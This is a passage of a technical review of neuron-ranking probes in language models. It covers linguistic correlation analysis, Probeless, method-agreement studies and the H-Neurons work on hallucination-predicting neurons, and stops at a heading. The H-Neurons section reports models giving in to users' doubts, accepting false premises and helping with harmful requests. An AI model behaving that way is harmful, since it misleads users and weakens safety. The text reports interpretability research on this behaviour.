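*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* calls choosing the penalty strengths by hand "cumbersome and error-prone" and replaces it with the automatic score described earlier, α(At − Ab) − β(Az − Al), where α and β are both 0.5. The first difference is the accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons (At) minus the accuracy with only the bottom 20% (Ab). The second is the accuracy lost to the penalty, which is the accuracy without it (Az) minus the accuracy with it (Al).

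The paper acknowledges that the 20% cutoff is arbitrary. With it fixed, the search didn't have to try every cutoff for every pair of regularization strengths, but a full run still took 12 hours on average.

Although α and β are equal, the two parts of the score can differ greatly in size. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the trained probe scored 90.16% when the researchers set all but the top 20% of activations to zero, and 16.86% when they kept only the bottom 20%. Half of that gap adds 36.7 points to the score, while losing two points of accuracy to the penalty would subtract just one, so the score depends almost entirely on the gap.

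The balance is very different if the researcher trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons, as in Durrani and colleagues' pseudocode. With 5% of BERT's neurons, retrained probes scored 95.92% on the top ones and 93.20% on the bottom ones. Half of that gap is 1.4 points, so a two-point loss of accuracy matters nearly as much. The same formula can therefore lead to very different penalties depending on how the researcher measures At and Ab.

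The 2020 search chose these strengths for BERT:

| Task | Labels | λ1 | λ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chunking (marking phrases) | 22 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| CCG tags (detailed syntactic roles) | 1,272 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

The λ1 for parts of speech is 100 times both the 2019 value and the value for CCG tags. On the 2019 grid, the pair 0.001 and 0.01 gave an accuracy of only 81.80%, so good values for one network and task can be poor for another. The variation also makes tasks harder to compare. If CCG tags seem to involve more neurons than parts of speech, the weaker penalty may be part of the reason.

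### The smallest sufficient set

A ranking of 9,984 neurons doesn't say where to stop. To find a stopping point, Durrani and colleagues use a second procedure:

1. Train a probe on all the neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Rank the neurons.
3. Train a new probe on the top 1%.
4. Add another 1% and retrain, until the accuracy is within a tolerance δ of the full probe's.

With δ set at one percentage point, the procedure kept 5% of BERT's neurons for part-of-speech tagging, or 499 of them.

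The size of the selected set depends on the tolerance. For the same task, the set in the 2020 paper had 400 neurons with δ at 0.5 and 250 with δ at 2. The 2023 tolerance of one point is looser than 0.5 but led to a larger set. A looser tolerance can't require more neurons if the ranking and the probes stay the same, so something else must have differed between the two studies. The gap of about 100 neurons gives a rough idea of how uncertain the exact size is.

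The penalty affects the target as well as the ranking. In the pseudocode, the full probe has the selected λ1 and λ2, so a penalty that lowers its accuracy also lowers the bar for the smaller set. On the 2019 grid, an unpenalized probe would set the bar at 93.01%, while a λ1 of 0.001 would set it at 81.80%. Measuring every set against the unpenalized accuracy would remove this problem. (The pseudocode also has a slip in its stopping rule. As printed, the loop ends after one step, because it stops whenever the set is smaller than the whole network. The text makes the intended rule clear.)

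The set is minimal only for the ranking used. If two nearly identical neurons both rank near the top, the set includes both, even if either alone would be enough. Another ranking might reach the same accuracy with fewer neurons.

Having many labels may also inflate the set. In the 2020 paper, CCG tagging needed 1,500 of BERT's neurons. With 1,272 tags, a ranking that begins with each tag's top neuron could fill most of the set with those neurons alone. The number of distinct top neurons is probably lower than 1,272, since some tags will share one. But the label count can't fully explain large sets, because chunking has only 22 labels and needed 1,000 neurons.

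### Why λ1 doesn't determine k

In the NeuroX toolkit, nearly all neurons have nonzero weights, whatever the value of λ1. NeuroX trains the probe with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. NeuroX never applies soft thresholding, so small weights don't settle at zero. It uses the same code for lasso probes, with λ2 set to zero.

Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, proves that weights don't settle even when the loss consists only of the L1 penalty. With plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate, every weight stays nonzero and ends up jumping back and forth across zero. The size of the jump is the learning rate times λ1, so a stronger penalty can leave a larger weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, a weight that starts at 0.5053 ends up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047 if λ1 is 1, but between 0.5053 and −0.4947 if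 λ1 is 100.

At the penalty strengths used for LCA, such jumps would be negligible under plain gradient descent. But Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If only the penalty contributes to a weight's gradient, λ1 cancels out and the steps are about as large as the learning rate, which is 0.001 by default in NeuroX. Kumar shows this cancellation for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. In a real probe, the loss also contributes to each weight's gradient, and its contribution varies from batch to batch, which can also keep the weights moving.

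Even a weight that landed on exactly zero wouldn't stay there. As Raff and Holt (2026) point out in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, automatic differentiation normally treats the slope of |w| as zero at w = 0. The L1 term then contributes no gradient at that point, so even the slightest gradient from the loss moves the weight away. Raff and Holt use a different rule, under which a weight at zero moves only if the loss gradient exceeds the L1 strength. The same threshold applies in an exact lasso solution.

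A researcher who wants exact zeros can use an existing method, though. In Raff and Holt's comparison of solvers on large datasets, the older liblinear was still the fastest and most versatile.

LCA can work without zeros because it selects neurons by a cutoff in the ranking. But the leftover weights still count towards the weight mass, and there are thousands of them. Take the label with weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose each of BERT's other 9,979 neurons has a leftover weight of 0.001. The leftovers add 9.98 to the mass of 2.0, and a quarter of the new total is about 3.0. The five large weights reach only 2.0, so LCA has to add 995 of the leftovers:

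| Size of each leftover weight | Weight mass | Neurons needed for 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 11.98 | 1,000 |

The number of salient neurons rises from 1 to 1,000 although the probe has learned nothing new about the property. Leftover weights this large clearly didn't dominate the 2019 results, since some labels needed fewer than ten neurons. But the learning rate and training length can affect the count, and the risk grows with the size of the network. Setting weights below a small cutoff to zero before summing the mass would reduce this risk.

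### The unsquared L2 penalty

NeuroX penalizes the norm of the weights, not its square, so the penalty's effective strength depends on the size of the weights. The equivalent λ2 in the LCA papers' formula is NeuroX's setting divided by twice the norm. The norm changes during training, so its final value isn't known until training ends. With PyTorch's default starting weights, a probe with 44 labels begins with a norm of about 3.8, and a setting of 0.01 acts like a λ2 of 0.0013. If the norm grows tenfold during training, the same setting acts like a λ2 of 0.00013.

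The starting norm also depends on the number of labels. For 1,272 CCG tags it is about 20.6, so the same λ2 initially has less than a fifth of the effect it has for parts of speech. If the researchers used this version of the penalty, a table of chosen λ2 values doesn't directly show which task had the stronger L2 penalty.

Unlike with a squared penalty, the best solution under the norm sets every weight in the probe to zero at once if λ is large enough, just as a group lasso drops a whole group.

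NeuroX sets the L1 and L2 penalty strengths to zero by default, so users who don't change them get a ranking from a logistic regression with no penalty.

### What a count of salient neurons measures

The number of salient neurons depends partly on how the penalties spread weight. If ten identical neurons carry a property and a lasso probe gives one of them all the weight, the cut at 25% of the total weight selects only that neuron. If an elastic net splits the weight equally among the ten, the same cut selects three.

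The scale of the activations also affects the ranking. NeuroX's training function doesn't standardize activations, so a neuron that varies little can get a large weight, and with it a large share of the weight mass. A single neuron like this can make a property look focused on a few neurons.

A label's frequency can also affect how many neurons LCA selects for it. Because LCA applies one λ1 to all labels, more of a rare label's weights end up near zero, which concentrates its weight mass in fewer neurons. Months of the year, which the 2019 study located in a couple of neurons, are rare in most text. But LCA also selected fewer than ten neurons for full stops, which occur in almost every sentence, so rarity can't explain every label with few neurons.

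To separate these effects from differences in the network, one could repeat the count at several penalty strengths, using standardized activations and equally frequent labels. If the count is higher for nouns than for determiners every time, the network probably spreads information about nouns more widely. The exact numbers would still depend on the penalty and the 25% cut.

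## What did linguistic correlation analysis find, and how good are its rankings?

Linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) showed that about 5% of a language model's neurons can predict a word's part of speech almost as accurately as all of them. But a random 5% comes within about two percentage points, so many other neurons also carry the information. LCA's rankings are better than chance, but how much better depends heavily on the test.

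### Masking neurons and retraining the probe

Dalvi and colleagues tested their 2019 rankings both by masking all but the top or bottom neurons in the trained probe and by training a new probe on the selected neurons alone. These are the accuracies, in percent, for English part-of-speech tagging in the translation model, where the probe scored 93.5% with all neurons:

| Share of neurons kept | Top, masking | Bottom, masking | Top, retraining | Bottom, retraining |
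|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

The top tenth beats the bottom tenth by 54 points with masking, but by only 8.5 with retraining.

The bottom neurons have tiny weights in the trained probe, so they would have scored poorly on the masking test however much information they carried. Their score of 15.8% is close to the 14.3% scored by the most heavily penalized probes.

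A new probe can use information that the first one didn't use, such as the information in a near-copy of a top neuron. Retraining also improves results with the top neurons, because their original weights were suited only to use alongside the other 90% of neurons.

Retraining on the lowest-ranked neurons gives good evidence of redundancy. A classifier retrained on only the 200 or so neurons that LCA ranked last, about a tenth of the total, still reaches 80.6% accuracy, and one retrained on the last 400 reaches 87.2%.

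It is less clear what kind of information is redundant. Guessing each word's most frequent tag scores 91.6%. The probe on all neurons beats this majority baseline by only 1.9 points, and the retrained top 20% scores slightly below it. A probe can do well by recognizing the word, for example by tagging "the" as a determiner, without any information about the word's role in the sentence. The 80.6% therefore shows that many neurons carry information about the word itself, but not that information from the context is equally widespread.

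Semantic tagging, which labels words by meaning, leaves more room above the baseline. The baseline scores 84.2% and the full probe 90.1%. Retraining on the top tenth of neurons gives 85.6%, so those neurons probably carry some information beyond the word's identity. The bottom tenth gives 73.4%. Even the full probe scored below the baseline in two of the 12 combinations of model, language and task, both in French.

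Dalvi and colleagues also compared the translation model with the language model. After retraining, the top tenth of neurons beat the bottom tenth by an average of 12.8 points in the translation model and 25.5 in the language model. They speculated that the translation model spreads its information more widely, but warned that the difference in architecture could be responsible. The translation model reads sentences in both directions, which should give it twice as many neurons, so a tenth would be about 200, compared with 100 in the language model. German, with a gap of 45.5 points, also raises the language model's average, which is 18.8 without it.

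### Why months need fewer neurons than nouns

In 2019, the number of salient neurons LCA found varied widely between labels. It found a couple for months of the year, fewer than ten for full stops, German postpositions and words such as "when" and "where", and several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Names of locations were also spread across many neurons. The labels with few salient neurons are closed classes, which rarely gain new words, while those with many are open classes, which often do.

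The same pattern appeared in transformers. Durrani and colleagues found determiners and numbers in as few as 10 neurons, while nouns and verbs took many more. They suggest that open-class words occur in more varied contexts and so need more neurons. Multilingual BERT gave similar results for parts of speech in English, German and French.

A simpler explanation is that some classes are easier to recognize from the word itself. There are only 12 months, and the ten words that most strongly activated one neuron in the 2019 translation model were nine months and "presidential". Numbers also fit this explanation because most consist of digits, even though there are endlessly many of them. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* describes the properties with few neurons as functional or unambiguous words that don't need context. Repeating the count for a dozen common nouns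 could help separate the two explanations by showing whether recognizing them still takes more neurons than recognizing the months.

Some neurons are also salient for several labels. Dalvi and colleagues found neurons shared by all forms of adjectives, plus others specific to comparatives or superlatives. One verb neuron had strongly positive activations for "supports" and strongly negative ones for "misappropriated", so it could help identify both present and past tense. Because of this overlap, adding up the counts for all labels would overstate the number of neurons involved.

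### Small sets in transformers

The 2020 study compared the smallest sufficient sets, with a tolerance of half a point, in BERT, XLNet, the recurrent language model ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo called T-ELMo:

| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
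| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG tags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

ELMo has less than a third as many neurons as BERT, but a linear probe needs nearly as many neurons from ELMo as from BERT for part-of-speech tagging and chunking. This is easier to explain if the probe needs a few hundred reasonably varied inputs to do these tasks than if each network stores this information in its own specialized group of neurons.

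The 2023 study tested this more directly by retraining probes on random and bottom neurons. It also added RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different training procedure. The small sets contain 5% of the neurons for part of speech and 10% for chunking, and accuracies are in percent:

| Task and model | All neurons | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
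| Part of speech, XLNet | 96.19 | 96.49 | 95.19 | 91.20 |
| Part of speech, RoBERTa | 96.72 | 96.48 | 94.38 | 93.21 |
| Chunking, BERT | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |
| Chunking, XLNet | 94.15 | 94.62 | 91.63 | 92.35 |
| Chunking, RoBERTa | 94.68 | 94.80 | 93.10 | 92.11 |

The top neurons score highest in every comparison, and the gap in points understates their advantage. For part of speech in BERT, the random set makes about 44% more errors than the top set. Still, the random sets are never more than three points behind, and for chunking in XLNet the bottom neurons beat the random ones. Durrani and colleagues conclude that the network contains many subsets of neurons that carry the same information.

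Multilingual BERT is the most extreme case. For English parts of speech, a probe scores 94.48% with all neurons, 94.60% with the top 5%, 94.55% with a random 5% and 94.48% with the bottom 5%. Any of the three 5% sets would pass as a minimal set under the study's one-point tolerance. The 5% figure therefore indicates how many neurons a probe needs, but it hardly matters which ones.

Masking neurons and training a new probe give very different results on the same network. When Durrani and colleagues kept a random 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero, the already trained probe scored 28.45% on parts of speech. A new probe trained on a random 5% of the neurons scored 94.12%.

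### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of inputs can memorize which word gets which tag. To measure this, the LCA studies used control tasks, an idea from Hewitt and Liang. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random tag, and a probe can learn to predict these tags only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, so a higher value means less memorization.

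For part of speech in BERT, selectivity was 14.49 with all neurons and 31.84 with the top 5%. Subtracting these from the accuracies on the real tags gives accuracies of about 82% and 64% on the control task's random tags, so the smaller probe memorizes less but still gets most of the random tags right.

Durrani and colleagues take the higher selectivity as support for their choice of neurons. But the smaller probe has only a twentieth of the full probe's weights. A probe on a random 5% of neurons would be just as small and would probably also memorize less than the full probe, so the higher selectivity is better evidence for using fewer neurons than for using these particular ones.

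### Layers

The top neurons for simple properties tend to be in lower layers, and those for complex syntax in higher ones. Most of the top neurons for predicting a word's suffix came from the first two layers, while the last layers contributed the most neurons for CCG tags. BERT's top neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers, but XLNet's were concentrated in a few, with almost none in the embedding layer. XLNet also used fewer neurons per label than the other models with about the same total, so its neurons were shared among fewer labels.

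The 2020 study presents this as more precise than training one probe per layer. In T-ELMo, earlier work had found that layer 1 was best for part of speech but that layers 2 and 3 were almost as good. LCA, which trains one probe on all layers together, selected neurons mostly from layer 1. But if the three layers carry much the same information, a penalized probe can take it from one and give the others little weight, so the concentration in layer 1 may come from the probe. The layer-by-layer result may describe the network more accurately.

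Activation scale may also affect which layers stand out. The broad trend from suffixes to syntax is still fairly believable because it matches the layer-by-layer probe results.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a specific task. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, compared BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet before and after this step. The top 5% of neurons hardly changed, and never scored below 94.7% on parts of speech. The bottom 5% changed a great deal in two of the models:

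| Bottom 5%, part of speech | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 94.9 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| After fine-tuning on sentiment (SST) | 94.2 | 60.4 | 35.2 |
| After fine-tuning on matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 94.6 | 84.3 | 10.3 |

The study concludes that linguistic information becomes less redundant in RoBERTa and XLNet but stays distributed in BERT. The top neurons for linguistic properties also moved to lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, which suggests that the upper layers had adapted to the new task.

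Always guessing the most common part of speech would probably score higher than 10.3%, so the probe may have failed to train properly on these neurons. The general trend doesn't depend on this figure, since probes on the bottom neurons lost accuracy on all six tasks in both RoBERTa and XLNet.

The results of removing whole layers fit the same explanation. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa lost 24.8 points without its bottom six layers and 2.0 without its top six. BERT lost 5.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. The study attributes the difference to where linguistic knowledge is stored in each model. But removing the bottom layers also gives the remaining layers inputs very different from those in pretraining, and this may lower RoBERTa's score more than BERT's.

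### A good probe or a good ranking?

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected to the usual practice of judging a ranking by how well the probe that produced it performs on the top neurons. That performance also depends on how strong the probe is, so it can be high for a poor ranking or low for a good one.

To separate the two, they tested two probes, each with the same seven rankings. One was the linear probe from LCA. The other was a Gaussian probe, which assumes that the activations for each label follow a normal distribution and ranks neurons by repeatedly adding the one that most improves its predictions. The seven rankings were one from each probe, one that uses no probe, the reverse of each of these three, and a random one. The tests covered 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, nine languages, and layers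 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 combinations.

In just under half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could affect the results more than the ranking did. In some, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its proper ranking. In others, the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe, because the activations didn't fit the Gaussian probe's assumption.

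The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity, so part of its success came from memorizing words. With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but its own ranking worked better with more neurons.

This criticism invalidates comparisons between methods that each use their own probe. It matters less for LCA's basic tests, which hold the probe fixed and compare top, random and bottom neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that, for a given probe, a ranking generally beat a random one, which in turn beat the reversed ranking. So LCA's ranking contains information about which neurons matter, but LCA's high accuracy alone doesn't show that its ranking is better than another method's.

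They also changed LCA's ranking rule, so their results don't apply exactly to the original. The published algorithm takes an equal share of each label's weight, but they described it as taking an equal number of neurons from each label, and for that reason ranked neurons by average absolute weight over all labels instead. Their version reportedly worked better in early experiments, and it gives less preference to neurons that specialize in one label.

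### A ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov's own method, Probeless, needs no training. To score a neuron, it averages the neuron's activations for each label and adds up the absolute differences between every pair of averages. If a neuron averages 0.8 on plural nouns and 0.3 on singular ones, its score is 0.5.

With two labels and standardized activations, Probeless's top-ranked neuron is the one that would enter a lasso probe first. With raw activations, Probeless favours neurons that vary a lot, whereas an unpenalized probe favours those that vary little. Probeless also scores each neuron separately, so it can't account for groups that work together. Sajjad and colleagues note this limitation for all methods of this kind. In the earlier example with P, Q and R, Probeless would rank R first even when all of R's information comes from P and Q.

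In the probing tests, Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings. It did better when Antverg and Belinkov changed the model's activations. They shifted the selected neurons' activations from the average for one label towards the average for another, with the largest shifts for the highest-ranked neurons. A shift succeeded if the model's new predicted word had the same dictionary form but a different attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made".

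For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons succeeded on 37% of words with the Probeless ranking and 29% with the linear one. Across 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, Probeless had the higher success rate in 19. In XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, Probeless had the higher rate in 11, the lower rate in 8 and the same rate in 5.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to find neurons that the model uses, but the test favours it. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the label averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences, so its neurons receive larger shifts than those of the other rankings. They had identified the same kind of problem with probes, where the test is too similar to one of the methods. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift.

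In their 2023 LCA study, Durrani and colleagues compared LCA with Probeless by retraining their own probe on the same number of top neurons from each ranking. For part of speech in BERT, LCA scored 95.92% and Probeless 95.45%. For chunking, the scores were 94.99% and 90.36%. But Antverg and Belinkov had criticized this kind of test, because it evaluates the neurons with the same type of probe that produced the LCA ranking.

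In the same study, Probeless scored 90.36% for chunking in BERT, below the 92.57% for random neurons, and it also trailed random neurons for chunking and semantic tags in RoBERTa. One likely reason is that the probe covered 13 layers, and successive layers hold similar versions of the same coordinates. If one coordinate separates the labels well, Probeless may select it from several layers and add little new information each time. This matters less in Antverg and Belinkov's work, which used one layer at a time. Probeless is therefore a reasonable choice within a layer, but across layers it would be safer to group correlated neurons first.

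### How much do the methods agree?

Fan and colleagues tried to evaluate neuron-ranking methods without using probes. Nobody knows which neurons truly encode a concept, so they treated each method as a voter and measured how much the methods agreed. They took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for each part of speech from layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R.

Their first score, AvgOverlap, is a method's average Jaccard similarity with the other methods. The second, NeuronVote, combines the methods' lists into one, with more points for higher positions, and measures a method's Jaccard similarity with the combined list. The comparison included IoU, which scores a neuron by how far the words that activate it strongly coincide with the words that have the label. The results for BERT, next to the accuracy of a separate unpenalized probe on the top 30 neurons, were:

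| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Accuracy with 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.92 |
| Elastic net (LCA) | 0.258 | 0.514 | – |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.93 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | – |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.81 |

Only the best pairs of methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, although the paper's headline finding is stated without that limit. The elastic net shared up to 66% with Probeless and 64% with the lasso, and the lasso shared 55% with Probeless. The average similarity between methods is much lower, as the first column shows.

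Some of the agreement also arises because the methods are similar. Fan and colleagues fixed both penalty strengths at 0.01, so the elastic net was a lasso with a weak L2 term added, and the two rankings will usually agree. The lasso and Probeless both favour neurons with large differences between label averages, at least for the first few choices. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the vote, and that a method that finds good neurons the others overlook would score badly.

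Ridge has the highest accuracy of the four methods in the last column but scores low in the vote. If several different sets of neurons can predict part of speech, a method can choose a good set that few others choose. Agreement then measures how typical a ranking is, while accuracy measures how useful its neurons are to a probe. There may be no single correct set for either measure to identify.

NeuronVote scores also depend on the layer. In BERT, the elastic net's score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, and the lasso's fell from 0.545 to 0.395, while Probeless only fell from 0.550 to 0.515. In the last layer of RoBERTa, ridge scored 0.510, the elastic net 0.380 and the lasso 0.350. Fan and colleagues suspect that neurons in the last layers are strongly correlated, which would make a lasso's choices less predictable. They didn't measure the correlations, but the elastic net's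 score between ridge and the lasso in RoBERTa fits this explanation.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) still treats elastic-net weights as one of several standard rankings, alongside Probeless and a ranking by highest activation. It says that the elastic net prevents redundant solutions in which the weights vary little. This is nearly the opposite of the reason Dalvi and colleagues gave, since the L2 term makes the weights of correlated neurons more alike.

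Newer studies also find much less agreement than Fan and colleagues' headline figure of 60%. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, ranked neurons using two measures of their activity. The two rankings supported similar detection accuracy, but their top 50 neurons shared only one, one, two and four neurons in the four comparisons. Even for the top 500, the Jaccard similarity stayed below 0.08. Blicharz and Grunwald found similarities of only 0.05 to 0.19 between lasso selections and neurons chosen for their individual AUC.

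These low figures are consistent with the earlier ones, because Fan and colleagues compared methods on the same activations within one layer, and the pairs of methods that agreed most were similar by design. Changing the measure of activity, or selecting neurons individually instead of jointly, changes the resulting list far more than it changes the accuracy.

Another way to judge rankings is to test what their neurons do inside the model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scoring methods this way, using one million prompts. Each method selects five neurons per layer, and the researchers group neurons into communities. They test whether a community is sufficient by keeping it and a fixed set of always-active neurons, and whether it is necessary by keeping only the always-active ones.

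Their baseline is stricter than a random draw. It shuffles neurons between communities but preserves each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appears, so a ranking can't beat it merely by including neurons that are important for everything. The eight methods use activations, gradients or both. None uses the weights of a trained probe, so the comparison doesn't show how LCA would do on the same test.

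## Did a lasso probe locate the neurons behind hallucination?

Lasso probes have located the neurons behind hallucination only in a weak sense. They can pick out a handful of neurons that help predict when a language model's answer is wrong, and other researchers have replicated this result. But nobody has shown that these neurons cause the wrong answers, and many other neurons seem to carry similar information.

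The claim originated in *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a hallucination as an answer that sounds plausible but is factually wrong, and an H-neuron as a neuron, or unit inside a feed-forward layer, associated with such answers. *H-Neurons* reports that in six open models, fewer than 0.1% of these feed-forward units are enough to predict hallucinations reliably.

### How the probe was built

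Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model and kept only the questions it got right every time, or wrong every time without refusing. This gave 1,000 examples of each kind and removed most lucky guesses and slips.

However, the filter could lead the probe to recognize unfamiliar subjects instead of false answers, because questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would control for the subject, but the filter discards every question that has both.

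GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that held the answer itself, such as a name. For every neuron and token, Gao and colleagues computed a measure called CETT:

CETT = (length of the vector the neuron adds to its layer's output) / (length of the layer's whole output)

A neuron's CETT value is loosely its share of the output, but the shares needn't add up to 1, because contributions can cancel. If one neuron adds 3 in some direction and another adds −2, the output is 1 and their CETT values are 3 and 2. CETT measures only the size of a neuron's contribution, not its direction.

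Each response gave two rows of training data, one with each neuron's average CETT over the answer words and one with its average over all the other words. The answer rows of wrong responses had the label 1. All other rows had the label 0, to keep the probe from selecting neurons that respond to any answer or to general features of the text. (The printed formula gives the label 1 to right answers, which contradicts the paper's text and is presumably a mistake.) An L1-penalized logistic regression on all the neurons then selected a subset of them.

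### How C was chosen

To set the penalty, Gao and colleagues tried a range of values for C and chose the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. For example, a value that gave 80% detection and left the model answering 60% of questions correctly would total 140. It would be chosen over a weaker penalty that raised detection to 82% but cut the model's accuracy to 55%, for a total of 137.

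The second score is meant to exclude neurons that the model needs for other things. It also favours short lists, because switching off more neurons usually does more damage. The figure of less than 0.1% therefore partly reflects the selection rule. The search for C also rewarded good performance on TriviaQA with the H-neurons switched off, so such performance would not be independent evidence about them.

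The scale of the features also matters. The method section doesn't mention standardizing CETT, and the raw values are tiny. A layer of Mistral-7B has 14,336 neurons, so if they all contributed equally and at right angles, each would have a CETT of about 0.008. Without standardizing, the L1 penalty would penalize most neurons heavily and favour those whose contributions vary most. Those may also be the neurons that affect a model most when altered.

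Gao and colleagues first define H-neurons as the neurons with non-zero weights, but in their overview figure and method section they count only those with positive weights, which contribute more to wrong answers. Their printed formula has no constant b, and CETT is never negative, so positive weights alone would give every answer a hallucination probability of at least 50%. Unless they left the constant out for brevity, the probe must also use negative weights, and counting only the positive ones understates how many neurons it uses.

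### Detection in six models

For testing, Gao and colleagues sampled a single response per question and used the probe trained on TriviaQA throughout. Besides new TriviaQA questions, they tried NQ-Open (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the selected neurons, then with an equal number of random ones, in percent:

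| Model | Selected per million neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 350 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
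| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons outperform random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the selected neurons score 43.1% and random neurons score 50.6%. Gao and colleagues overlook this case when they describe the advantage as consistent across all models and settings. Only about nine neurons were selected for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 160 for Mistral-7B.

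The last column is hard to interpret. The right response to a question about an invented medicine is to decline to answer. If most responses in that test were instead confidently made-up answers, a probe that flagged nearly every response as a hallucination would score well. That might be why even a probe on random neurons reaches 80.9% on Mistral-7B.

Very small sets also benefit most from selection. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) show this in *NeuroActiSep* with a different ranking method. They scored each neuron by how much its average contribution, measured before the model began its answer, differed between questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. They then trained new probes on the top neurons and on random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the top neurons beat the random average at every size from 4 to 256, and the gap was widest for the smallest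 sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the top neurons never beat the random average for one of the three models.

Random sets of several thousand neurons did slightly better than the same number of top-ranked neurons, even on the dataset used for the ranking. In Mistral-7B, for example, the random sets had an AUC of 0.829, against 0.825 for the top neurons. Nine or 160 selected neurons can therefore do much better than random ones even if the signal is spread across much of the network.

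### Scaling the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activations of the positive-weight neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models generated text. They measured how often a model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, dropped a correct answer when the user questioned it, or helped with a harmful request, but not how often it made ordinary factual errors.

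All four kinds of compliance generally rose with the factor, and rose faster in the smaller models. Some of the curves did not rise steadily; in Gemma-3-4B, for example, giving in to the user's doubts first became more common and then less common. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

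Gao and colleagues report no control in which they scaled random neurons by the same factors. Tripling the activations of any neurons with large contributions might make a model worse at noticing false premises or refusing harmful requests. Most users usually want a model to follow the passage in the prompt, so a change in that behavior needn't reflect the same tendency as a change in refusals. Gao and colleagues also write that simple scaling isn't enough to control hallucination effectively.

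The researchers also applied the trained probes to the base versions of the models, from before instruction tuning. The probes still ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance, so the signal probably arises in pretraining. But this test didn't include probes on random neurons, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons predict wrong answers better than others would.

### The re-examination

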